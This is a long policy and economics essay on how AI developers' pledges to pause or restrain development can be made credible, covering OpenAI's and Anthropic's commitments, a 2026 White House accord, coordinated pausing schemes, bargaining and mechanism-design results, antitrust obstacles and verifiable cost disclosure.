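| Conditional pledge | Enough others joining | Whoever enforces the underlying promise | It argues that the condition is not met |

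A contract is a weaker commitment than it looks. Alaga and Schuett note in their proposal *Coordinated pausing* (Centre for the Governance of AI, 2023) that many legal systems make it hard to force a party to do what it agreed to do, so a developer could pay the fine instead of pausing. They suggest tying penalties to revenue. But American courts generally refuse to enforce a contractual penalty far larger than the loss it compensates for, and a penalty big enough to deter a developer that is unlikely to be caught would often be that large. Cloud providers might be more effective, since they could write into their terms of service that customers lose access to computing power during a pause.

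Statutes can impose larger penalties and bind developers that never agreed to them. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed mandatory tests modelled on aircraft regulation. Qualified outsiders would check every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Amodei also asked for safeguards against political favouritism in the government's use of its power to block releases. These safeguards matter here because a rule won't deter a developer that expects the president to waive it. Alaga and Schuett add that a government friendly to industry might expect its regulator not to enforce a pause.

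### OpenAI's charter and its computing pledge

OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, contains the most drastic promise by any leading developer. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does, OpenAI commits to stop competing with it and start assisting it. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

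By June 2026 OpenAI's rival Anthropic had claimed something close to this. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that if AI keeps improving with computing power for only another year or two, the world is "likely" to get what he calls a country of geniuses in a datacenter. OpenAI could reply that it expects to get there first, that this isn't what it means by AGI, or that Anthropic is not value-aligned, and OpenAI itself would judge whether each of those replies was right.

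A state attorney general might have some influence over whether OpenAI honors the clause. According to the *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned over OpenAI's restructuring, the clause survived the restructuring with the rest of the charter, and attorneys general oversee the nonprofit's control of the company. But an attorney general seems unlikely to order OpenAI to help a competitor. OpenAI also seems less committed to the idea than it was. index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* reports that the company's April 2026 statement of principles leaves out stepping aside for a rival, although OpenAI did not remove the clause from the charter.

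In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over the next four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The research team's two leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received its 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

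Outsiders could not check this, partly because of the pledge's wording. It referred to computing power secured by mid-2023, so if OpenAI's total grew tenfold, 20% of the original amount would be 2% of the new total. OpenAI also didn't say how quickly it would hand the computing power over, and the four years don't end until July 2027. A pledge to give the team a stated number of chip-hours every quarter and publish the figures would have been much easier to enforce.

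### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out stricter safeguards for more capable models. In it, Anthropic pledged to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the models got ahead of the safeguards, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

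The company removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone. It replaced the commitment with safety goals that it called "nonbinding but publicly-declared". It also told Business Insider that competition had increased, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

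Many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word, and thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of them concluded that safety commitments from any lab are worthless. In Anthropic's defence, it made the change openly, it had always been able to amend the policy, and it wrote that it had not yet faced a situation where it would have to pause while others raced ahead. But this gives a negotiator little reassurance, because Anthropic explained that it was restructuring the policy before reaching the higher levels, when the demanding part of the promise would have taken effect.

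The pledge did change what Anthropic did while compliance was manageable. The company says it developed better filters against chemical and biological weapons to comply with its own rules, and put the stricter safeguards into effect in May 2025 at "reasonable costs". But as the rules began to apply that month, it adopted a version that no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders who might steal a model. Anthropic said the dangers in question didn't call for that protection. That may be true, but an outsider would have had more confidence in the judgement if Anthropic had made it a year earlier.

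The revision is also evidence of the terms on which Anthropic would pause. A company that gives up a much-praised promise, even though doing so hurts its reputation somewhat, probably does think it would lose a lot by pausing alone. Its leaders have said the same since, but the revision is better evidence than their statements because it hurt the company. Anthropic's delay of its next training run in November, which no published rule required, suggests that it will still accept short pauses.

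### The White House Accord

The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page accord of 29 September 2026, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each signatory agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all this. None of these measures requires a company to pause.

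No court can enforce the AI Responsibility Accord, which President Trump called "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so each company may choose an auditor and a standard that suit it. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's analysis, adds that the accord mentions turning the measures into law only as something that may make sense "over time".

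The 2026 accord could easily become a temporary measure with no end date, as an earlier set of commitments did. In July 2023 leading developers made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, including one to test their models for dangerous abilities. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies intended these commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. More than three years later Congress still had not passed such regulations, though several states had acted.

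The meeting on 3 December made the accord easier to check. CNA reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They made a weaker commitment on boards, saying only that they "will aim" to have a committee meet by the same January date. Outsiders should be able to find out whether a company has hired an auditor. If a signatory misses the December deadline without consequences, other governments will have good reason to discount its larger promises.

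### Pledges that depend on others

A developer's greatest fear is often pausing alone, so it may sign a pledge that takes effect only when others join, even if it would refuse an unconditional one. The Montreal Protocol, for example, came into force only after at least 11 states, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled, had ratified it.

A pledge that binds a developer only if its rival signs too can also reveal how large a hazard the developer expects. In the earlier example of two firms, a developer that expected a hazard of 0.2 a year preferred joint pacing to joint racing. If it signs, the firms either pace together or race together, so it never has to pace alone and has no reason to refuse. A developer that expected a hazard of 0.02 preferred joint racing, so it would not sign. An unconditional pledge would not distinguish the two developers,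 because neither would want to pause alone.

A conditional pledge makes a developer's claim more credible only if the pledge binds once the condition is met and the condition might be met. A lab that is sure China will refuse to join can safely sign a pledge conditional on China joining, and get credit for it.

Requiring more signatories better protects those who sign against being left behind, but makes the agreement more likely to fail. If each of five labs is independently 80% likely to sign, the chance that all five do is only 33%. If four are enough, the chance of success rises to 74%, but a fifth lab that hasn't signed may then race ahead.

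Anthropic now makes conditional pledges of this kind. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to delaying a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace its research staff or double the pace of AI progress, in two situations. If Anthropic has a significant lead, it would delay the model, but only while the lead lasts. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case that the risk is contained, it would delay until its own protection was at least as good as theirs.

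If Anthropic is level with several rivals and one of them is careless, neither pledge applies, though a race is most dangerous in this situation and Anthropic would lose the most by pausing alone. The policy does say the company would strongly consider pausing in other cases. Anthropic also admits it will often lack the information to know whether the conditions hold.

OpenAI attached the opposite kind of condition to its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Since April 2025, the framework has allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The clause protects OpenAI from losing business to a reckless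 competitor. But if several developers had such clauses, one careless release could lead all of them to loosen their rules.

#### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett's scheme makes the pause depend on test results. Developers test their most capable models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, holds back similar models and stops publishing related research, and the other developers do the same once they hear of the failure. They all then work on safeguards and resume only when the models pass, preferably at a stricter standard than the one that started the pause. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme.

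| Version | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
| Contract between developers | The other developers, through penalties | The developers together |
| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett think a shared auditor comes close to the best balance between what would be useful and what developers might accept, with a legal requirement to follow eventually.

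Under the scheme, a developer loses less by admitting that its model is dangerous, because its rivals have to stop too. How much less depends on which of the rivals' models count as "similar", a term the proposal doesn't define. If the definition is narrow, the developer that reports a failure may be the only one to stop.

The scheme also creates new reasons to cheat. A developer that has fallen behind might welcome a failed test as a chance to catch up, and a leader might trigger a pause dishonestly to hold its rivals back. Developers could also train their models to pass the tests without making the models safer. Secret test questions and protection for whistleblowers would help with some of these problems.

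Antitrust law is another obstacle, since rivals who agree to limit their output usually break it. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to "pace" development. Alaga and Schuett suggest that each developer sign a separate agreement with an auditor or industry body, so that competitors never discuss a pause with one another.

### Room for new information

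Developers have good reasons to want some flexibility, since a test might turn out to be faulty or a new safeguard might make a pause unnecessary. But a clause that releases a developer from a pause that has become pointless may also release it from one that is merely expensive, and others often can't tell which is the case.

Anthropic revised its commitments partly because of difficulties it had foreseen and partly because of ones it had not. After 2023, it learned that its thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected and that governments were slow to act. But it had known from the start that it probably couldn't meet the later requirements alone, and had hoped that governments would help by the time it reached them. A developer that can foresee such a difficulty should write the exception into the promise at the start, so that others can take it into account when deciding how much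 the promise is worth.

An exit fee would discourage developers from leaving a pause for trivial reasons. Suppose a developer would normally gain $100 million by leaving, but there is a small chance that the pause will turn out to be pointless and staying in it would cost the developer $2 billion. With an exit fee of $500 million, the developer would stay in the first case and leave in the second. The fee wouldn't work if the developer could also gain $2 billion by overtaking a rival. An outside arbitrator would then have to decide whether the developer's reason for leaving was good enough.

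Advance notice is easier for a developer to provide. If a developer had to announce a change six months before it took effect, rivals and governments could respond before the developer gained anything from it, and the developer could still change its mind. Anthropic's board must approve changes to the company's policy, in consultation with a trust the company set up to protect its mission, but the company only has to publish them by the day they take effect.

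## Terms that lead a developer to reveal its cost by choosing

A counterpart that can't trust what a developer says about its cost can offer it two deals and see which one it takes. Economists call such a set of offers a menu if each type of developer prefers a different one. In the running example, where a month of pause costs the developer either 1 or 2 units, the counterpart's best menu offers 5 months of pause for 8 units or 3 months for 6.

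| | 5 months for 8 units | 3 months for 6 units |
|---|---|---|
| Low-cost developer's gain | 3 | 3 |
| High-cost developer's gain | −2 | 0 |
| Counterpart's gain | 9.5 | 7.5 |

The high-cost developer takes the short pause, because it would lose 2 units on the long one. The low-cost developer gains 3 units from either pause, so a careful counterpart would offer slightly more for the long one to make sure this developer chooses it.

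Those 3 units are the low-cost developer's information rent, which the counterpart has to pay if it also wants a deal with a high-cost developer. A high-cost developer needs 2 units for each month of pause, and a low-cost developer that took the same deal would keep 1 of those units as profit. Each month in the short deal therefore adds 1 unit to what the counterpart must pay for the long one. This is why the high-cost developer pauses for 3 months, when it would pause for 4 if the counterpart knew its cost. A fourth month would be worth 2.5 units to the counterpart and cost 2, a gain of half a unit, but it would also add 1 unit to what the counterpart has to pay a low-cost developer.

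The counterpart gains 8.5 units on average from the menu, compared with 8 from its best single offer and 10.25 if it knew the cost. The pause lasts 4 months on average with either the menu or the single offer, so the menu has no benefit here for someone who cares only about the pause's length. The menu matters more when the counterpart suspects that the cost is low. If it thinks a low cost is twice as likely as a high one, its best single offer is 5 months for 5 units, which a high-cost developer refuses. Its best menu is 5 months for 7 units or 2 months for 4, so a high-cost developer still pauses for 2 months. Excluding high-cost developers altogether is best for the counterpart only when the chance of a low cost reaches 80%.

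### Keeping to the menu

A menu works only if the counterpart sticks to it. Once a developer chooses the 3-month pause, the counterpart believes the developer's cost is 2 units a month, and both would gain from adding a fourth month for slightly more than 2 units. But a low-cost developer that expected this would also choose the short pause. It would receive about 8 units for 4 months, a gain of 4 instead of 3.

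A second negotiation makes the problem worse. Suppose the counterpart uses what it learned from the first pause to set terms for another one a year later. It would offer a developer that took the long pause 5 units for 5 more months, from which the developer would gain nothing. It would offer one that took the short pause 8 units for 4 months. A low-cost developer that chooses the short pause can therefore expect to gain 3 units now and 4 later. To match that, the counterpart would have to offer 12 units for the first long pause. But a high-cost developer would then take the long pause too, gain 2 units and refuse the second deal, so the choice would reveal nothing about a developer's cost.

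The counterpart could avoid this by binding itself to offer the same menu both times. Governments may find that hard, since a new administration or legislature will want to use what it knows.

### Menus for pauses and tests

A menu can offer different amounts of testing as well as different lengths of pause. For example, a regulator could let developers choose between two testing programmes. Developers that accepted the full set of tests would get free use of a government facility and a quick decision on release. Those that chose a shorter set would pay for the tests themselves and wait longer for a decision.

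An exemption should also cost the developer something, because every developer would want a free one. A regulator might let a developer skip a test if it releases the model to only a few customers at first. A developer that can run the test cheaply would rather do that and sell to everyone.

The concessions don't have to be worth the same to both types of developer. In the original menu, a high-cost developer would switch to the long pause only if it valued the concessions more than twice as much as the example assumes. A smaller change would alter the low-cost developer's choice. If its true cost is 1.2 units a month instead of 1, it gains 2 units from the long pause and 2.4 from the short one, so it chooses the short pause. Raising the concessions for the long pause from 8 units to 8.4 would fix this. Some concessions also partly undo the restraint they are meant to secure, especially extra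 computing power that the developer can use as soon as the pause ends.

### Why some worthwhile deals fail

So far only the developer has had private information, but in a real negotiation the counterpart has some too, since a government knows better than a developer what it would give up for a pause. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that no procedure can complete every worthwhile deal between two such parties if either may refuse and nobody else contributes money. The result covers every possible bargaining procedure, because each has an equivalent in which both sides report their values honestly to a coordinator.

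The reason is that both parties must be paid to be honest. A party will exaggerate unless it would lose the two parties' entire joint gain if the deal failed. So for every worthwhile deal to go through, each party must receive, on average, all of that gain. In the earlier example, where the seller's cost and the buyer's value could each be anything from 0 to 100, the average gain is 16.7, counting meetings without a deal as zero. Paying it to both parties takes 33.3, so an outsider would have to supply the missing 16.7.

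Without an outsider, the buyer and seller can get at most the 84% of possible gains mentioned earlier. One way to achieve this is for both to name a price and, if the buyer's is higher, trade halfway between the two. In equilibrium, a seller with a cost of 40 asks for 51.7 and a buyer with a value of 60 offers 48.3, so they miss a deal worth 20. About 44% of worthwhile deals fail this way, but they are the smaller ones.

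| Assumption | Does it fit a pause? |
|---|---|
| Both sides have private information | Usually, though not in the running example |
| Costs and values can lie anywhere in a range | Yes |
| Neither side is sure that a deal is worthwhile | Yes for a long pause, less so for a short one or a cheap test |
| The two sides' values are unrelated | Doubtful, because evidence of danger affects both |
| Either side can refuse | Yes for a voluntary accord, no for a statute |
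| No outsider contributes | Depends on whether a government or foundation will pay |
| They trade one indivisible item | No, because a pause can be longer or shorter |

If only two costs and two values are possible, an efficient deal may exist. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, a seller whose cost is 1 or 4 and a buyer whose value is 0 or 3 can trade at a price of 2 whenever both are willing. But even a small chance of values in between brings the problem back, and a developer's true cost could be almost anything. Economists have also extended the analysis from one item to several. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) includes international agreements on connected policies among negotiations of this kind.

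The other assumptions suggest ways around the problem. If everyone knows that a restraint is worth more than it could cost, the parties can agree on a price without learning the exact cost, which is a reason to start with the most obviously worthwhile tests. A subsidy would also help, perhaps a taxpayer-funded testing facility. A government that can compel developers to take part could in principle achieve what no voluntary deal can, but some developers would then be worse off than with no agreement.

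#### More parties

Larger groups find it harder to agree. *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) studies yes-or-no decisions that need everyone's consent, where each party privately knows how much it would gain or lose. If these gains and losses are independent, under mild conditions the chance that the group agrees to a worthwhile proposal falls towards zero as the group grows.

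Suppose several labs want to build a shared testing facility that costs $20 million per lab. Each lab values it at either $10 million or $40 million, with equal probability, and joins only if it expects to gain. A lab that values the facility at $40 million is tempted to say $10 million and let the others pay. Its only reason to tell the truth is the risk that a low answer will stop the project. For the contributions to cover the cost, the facility must be at least twice as likely to go ahead when a lab reports $40 million as when it reports $10 million.

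The table assumes a simple rule: the labs build the facility if enough of them report the high value. Under this rule, one lab out of two easily has that much influence, but one lab out of 20 has it only if the group requires so many high reports that the project usually fails.

| Number of labs | Chance that the facility is worth building | Chance that the labs build it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 75% |
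| 5 | 81% | 50% |
| 20 | 94% | 13% |

The labs could exclude anyone who doesn't pay from using the facility, which would make the labs that value it highly more willing to contribute. Exclusion doesn't work for the safety benefits of a pause, because a lab that contributed nothing would still enjoy them. The leading American labs may be few enough to agree voluntarily, but an agreement among dozens of developers and governments would probably need compulsory contributions.

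### Comparing rivals' claims

A counterpart can concede less to get an honest claim from a developer if it can compare that claim with something else. In 1985 Andrei Shleifer proposed that regulators set each firm's price based on the costs of similar firms, so that a firm can't raise its price by having or reporting a high cost. In 1988 Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed that a comparison can remove the information rent entirely, even if the parties are only somewhat alike.

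Suppose two developers have the same cost 80% of the time. The counterpart offers each of them the deals it would offer if it knew their costs, which are 5 months for 5 units if the developer reports a low cost and 4 months for 8 units if it reports a high one. A developer that reports a high cost must also accept a bet. It receives 1.33 units if its rival reports a high cost too, and pays 5.33 if its rival reports a low one. If the rival is honest, a developer whose cost really is high breaks even on the bet on average. A developer whose cost is low would lose 4 units on average, which cancels the 4 units it would otherwise gain by lying.

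The less similar the developers' costs are, the larger the bet has to be. If their costs match only 60% of the time, a developer has to stand to win 8 units or lose 12. An honest high-cost developer would then have a 40% chance of losing 12 units on a deal that pays it 8, and would probably refuse to sign.

Collusion is a bigger danger. If both developers always report high costs, each wins its bet, and a low-cost developer gains 5.33 units in total, more than it could have gained by lying without the bet. They don't need to discuss it, since a developer that expects its rival to report a high cost does best by doing the same. Collusion is easy to arrange with two or three leading labs. A report from a smaller lab with no stake in the deal would be a useful check, although its technology may not be similar enough to theirs.

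The comparison also works better for testing and monitoring costs than for lost competitive position. Labs that use similar chips and tests should spend similar amounts on testing and monitoring, but a pause won't hurt their competitive positions equally, because the leader may lose its lead while a follower gains time to catch up.

### Rationing hardship claims

When the same developer faces many decisions, the counterpart can limit how often it may claim hardship. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, proved that if the decisions are independent and each party's claims must match the frequencies that everyone expects, the losses from private information become negligible as the number of decisions grows. (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) later corrected the published definition of approximate truthfulness, but the theorem stands.)

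A hypothetical developer goes through ten rounds of safety tests, with weeks of testing in place of months of pause. In each round, a week of testing costs it 1 or 2 units, with equal probability, and it learns all ten costs before reporting. It must claim a high cost in exactly five rounds. In each of those rounds it does 4 weeks of testing and receives 8 units, and in each of the others it does 5 weeks and receives 5 units.

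The developer will receive 65 units for 45 weeks of testing, whatever it says. It can only choose which rounds are short, and it does best to shorten the expensive ones. If it reported an expensive round as cheap and a cheap round as expensive, it would test for 5 weeks at 2 units a week and 4 weeks at 1, at a total cost of 14 units. If it told the truth about both rounds, it would test for 4 weeks at 2 units and 5 weeks at 1, at a total cost of 13.

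The developer won't always have exactly five expensive rounds, so it sometimes has to misreport, on average in about 1.2 rounds out of ten. A developer with six expensive rounds loses 5 units over the series, one with four expensive rounds gains 4 units, and the average is a loss of about 0.6. A developer that signed before learning its costs would therefore need only a small payment to join, and the counterpart would keep about 10.2 units a round, compared with 8.5 from the menu.

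In the worst case, which has about a one in a thousand chance, all ten rounds are expensive and the developer loses 25 units. In a longer version of their paper, Jackson and Sonnenschein (2004) deal with such cases by letting a party leave after seeing the outcome, as long as it leaves the whole scheme and not just the rounds it dislikes. With only ten rounds, it is expensive for the counterpart to keep the developer from leaving. If the counterpart adds 1 unit per round to the payment, a developer with up to seven expensive rounds will stay, but there is still a 5% chance that it will have more and leave. The counterpart's average also falls to about 8.7 units a round, only slightly better than under the menu.

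Rationing can still help when there are few decisions. In one of Jackson and Sonnenschein's examples, two people vote on two issues and each must say which matters more to them. When they disagree about an issue that matters more to one of them, the chance that the wrong person wins falls from a half to a quarter. *A note on linked bargaining* describes a mechanism that allows a slightly richer set of reports and approaches efficiency much faster as the number of bargains grows.

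#### Persistent costs and coordinated claims

A more serious problem is that the quota assumes costs are independent between rounds. If tests are expensive for a developer because of how it builds its models, they will probably be expensive in every round. A quota of five claims would then treat an honest high-cost developer as if it were exaggerating half the time. Rationing can show which tests burden a developer most, but not whether its costs are high overall.

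The rounds would also take place over several years, but the theorem assumes that a party reports on all of them at once. A developer that expected the regime to collapse would use its hardship claims early, and one with claims left at the end would use them whether or not the last tests were expensive.

Three or more developers could also coordinate their claims, for example by all claiming hardship for the same dangerous-capability test so that nobody runs the full version. Jackson and Sonnenschein propose checking whether the pattern of reports looks like what honest parties would produce, and replacing suspicious reports with random ones. This check is harder to apply to AI developers, because labs with similar technology may honestly find the same test expensive. The organiser would need to know how often honest claims coincide, and three labs and ten rounds would provide little evidence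 of that.

### Confidential reports to a mediator

A developer may be more willing to tell the truth if its rivals won't hear it. In *Mediation and Peace*, Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) studied a mediator who hears from each side in private and then recommends a settlement that either side may reject. They found that this mediator can prevent conflict as often as an arbitrator who can enforce decisions.

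Suppose two countries are bargaining over benefits of AI worth 100 units. Each privately knows whether its unreleased models are advanced or lagging, and each has a 60% chance of being advanced. If the talks fail, they race, which destroys 20 units. If both are advanced or both are lagging, each would get 40 from the race. Otherwise, the advanced country would get 72 and the lagging one 8.

If the countries talk directly and honestly, an advanced country that learns its rival is lagging will insist on 72 units. A lagging country therefore has a strong reason to claim to be advanced. To discourage false claims, talks between two countries that both claim to be advanced must fail 87% of the time, which makes the overall chance of a race 31%.

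A mediator can improve on this by sometimes proposing an equal split when one country is advanced and the other is lagging. An advanced country that receives this proposal can't tell which kind of rival it faces, and on average it would do no better by racing. A lagging country then loses less by admitting to the mediator that it lags, so talks between two countries that both claim to be advanced need to fail only 69% of the time. The overall chance of a race falls to 25%.

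Whether a mediator helps depends on what the parties are keeping secret. *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (Fey and Ramsay 2010) found that parties can reach any outcome by talking directly that they could reach through a mediator, because they have the same reason to lie to the mediator as to each other. Hörner and colleagues explain that each side's secret in that model is its own cost of war, while in theirs it is strength, which affects what both sides would get. Safety cost is closer to a side's own cost of war, so a mediator is more promising for claims about how advanced a country's models are than for claims about what a pause would cost it.

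The mediator must also be willing to end the talks when both sides claim to be strong, even though an agreement might still be possible. A diplomat who wants credit for a deal, or a standards body that depends on the labs for funding, would be tempted to keep trying. Hörner and colleagues warn that mediation may be no better than direct talks if the mediator can't commit to quitting.

If a government is paying for the pause and relies on the labs' reports to set the price, the labs could all get more by lying to the mediator, unlike two countries dividing a fixed total. With only two labs, each may also be able to work out the other's report from the terms it receives, unless the mediator deliberately makes those terms less precise.

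### Who could lawfully run such a scheme

The counterpart in the running example could be a group of rival labs, but in the United States a deal in which rivals paid a developer to slow down would probably be illegal. The Sherman Act prohibits competitors from unreasonably restraining trade, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's analysis, explains that courts could treat an agreed slowdown as a restriction on output. If courts decided that restricting output was the deal's only purpose, they would condemn it without weighing its benefits, and a safety justification would probably not save it. They would view an agreement to invest jointly in safety research more favourably if each lab still chose its own pace. A statute on cooperative research offers only partial protection.

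Exchanging cost data also carries antitrust risk. Antitrust agencies said in 2014 that companies could usually share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that this statement covered information such as threat signatures and defensive measures, not costs, output or strategic plans. Labs that told one another what a pause would cost them would be sharing sensitive information of the latter kind.

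A government agency is better placed to run these schemes. It could offer each developer a menu separately, collect cost reports and compare them without passing them on. An independent body might do the same under government supervision, along the lines of the separate agreements that Alaga and Schuett suggest, but that body shouldn't be run for profit. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example with values from 0 to 100, a broker who maximises profit arranges a deal only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 50, which captures half of the possible gains.

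#### The dispute over a waiver

In September, Amodei requested a "narrow" waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's Chris Lehane thought the waiver unnecessary. Altman also didn't want to wait for an exemption before addressing safety, according to the Los Angeles Times. By 7 October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

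Antitrust officials were mostly sceptical of an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both new regulations and an exemption, because the combination could protect them from new competitors. Mondaq reports that Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, thought legitimate safety work needed no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, also suggested that existing law was sufficient, and offered to meet any lab with a concern.

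These statements conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different activities. Lehane and Kanter discussed cooperation on safety, which can include sharing warnings about dangerous models or developing tests together. The "Pacing" essay also called for joint limits on the speed of development, which are much harder to defend under existing law. Shared testing may therefore need no waiver, but a pause that rivals negotiate and pay for among themselves probably does.

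Lawyers disagree about the cases in between. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, thinks the law protects agreements that prevent a catastrophe. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the labs have hurt their case by talking about slowing down rather than emphasising common safety procedures. Even common procedures can lead to antitrust penalties if companies agree not to exceed them. The European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars after they worked together on cleaner exhaust systems and then agreed not to do better than the law required.

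Official guidance would help, but companies have had little of it. The antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. A public consultation closed in May 2026, but the agencies still hadn't replaced the guidelines when AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reviewed the subject later that year. Only Congress can create a new antitrust exemption, but a developer could ask the Justice Department to review a specific scheme in advance. A favourable letter would make prosecution unlikely. It wouldn't prevent private lawsuits, although a court might find its reasoning persuasive.

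## Disclosing and auditing evidence of cost

A developer can sometimes back up a claim about cost with records. If it tells a regulator that a round of safety tests cost $40 million, it can produce the payroll, the invoices and the logs of the chips it used. A developer whose tests cost $10 million would have to forge records to support the same claim. But a developer with genuine records still chooses which of them to show, if any.

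In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that staying silent may not help much. Suppose a regulator reimburses developers for testing. Each developer's true cost is equally likely to be $10 million, $20 million, $30 million, $40 million or $50 million, and it can either prove that cost or say nothing. If everyone stayed silent, the regulator would pay each of them the average, $30 million. Developers with costs of $40 million or $50 million would get more by showing their records. Once they do, the average among the silent developers is $20 million, so developers with a cost of $30 million show their records too. That lowers the payment for silence to $15 million, and developers with a cost of $20 million do the same. Only developers with a cost of $10 million have nothing to gain by proving it, so the regulator can infer the cost of any developer that stays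 silent. Economists call this process unravelling.

Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, point out that unravelling can fail if the listener has only a few possible responses. Suppose the regulator decides only whether to grant an exemption, and grants it if it expects the cost to be at least $35 million. The four developers with costs of $20 million or more can each prove that their cost is "at least $20 million". Their costs average $35 million, so all four get the exemption, including two that the regulator would have refused if it had known their exact costs. The two with the highest costs have no reason to prove more, because they get the exemption anyway. The regulator can prevent this by assuming that the true cost is the lowest figure in any range a developer gives.

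Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, ran experiments with both provable and unprovable messages. Subjects broadly responded to commitment as the theory predicts, but some senders communicated more than predicted.

### Why silence is hard to interpret

A developer may be silent because it has no evidence, a possibility Ronald Dye analysed in 1985. Suppose half the developers in the reimbursement example never kept separate records of their testing costs, and the regulator can't tell which ones. Developers that can prove a cost of $10 million or $20 million can then stay silent too, and the regulator pays each silent developer about $26 million. That is more than those developers spent, but only about half of what a $50 million developer without records spent. If just one developer in ten lacked records, the payment would fall to about $17 million, and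 only developers with costs of $10 million would still withhold their evidence.

A regulator can learn more from a developer's failure to provide evidence if it requires developers to keep records from the start. A shared testing regime could require them to log the staff time and computing power used for every test. Such records would not help verify the value of a lost lead, which a developer can estimate but not prove.

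The listener also has to know whether the developer wants its costs to look high or low. In August, OpenAI gave a figure of about 20% for the overhead of one monitoring system, but it gave no figure when it extended monitoring in September. Someone who thinks OpenAI wants its safety costs to look high will suspect that the September figure was low, while someone who thinks it wants to reassure investors will suspect that the figure was high. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) cites a result that unravelling is certain if there is no circle of types that each want to pass for the next. A low-cost developer seeking relief and a high-cost developer about to sell shares can form such a circle, because each would like to pass for the other, and both may then prefer silence to proving their true costs.

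Developers can also mislead people with accurate figures by choosing which ones to publish. Suppose a developer measures a safeguard's overhead on ten kinds of work, and each result is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20%. The expected overhead is 10%, but the highest of the ten results will average about 18%. A listener who knows there were ten measurements can allow for this. Otherwise, the two sides should agree which workloads count before anyone measures them.

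A disclosure that helps the developer isn't necessarily misleading. In an example from *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026), one player truthfully commits to how it will answer a particular move. The commitment makes that move safe enough for a cautious opponent to choose, which raises the disclosing player's payoff from 2 to 3.

### Warnings that rivals cannot check

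Evidence of danger raises similar problems. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, considers two competing labs, each with a private early warning system. Each lab decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A lab that receives a warning may suspect its rival of exaggerating the risk to slow it down, so even evidence of imminent danger may not lead the labs to act together.

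The model has two main results. The first is a "hysteresis trap", in which labs fear losing their position in the race and so set too high a risk threshold for acting. Even a compelling warning then fails to trigger coordinated action. The second is that a lab that selects evidence to make a warning look more severe can undermine trust in shared evidence generally. A warning is as credible as possible only if the rival is close to verifying the evidence for itself.

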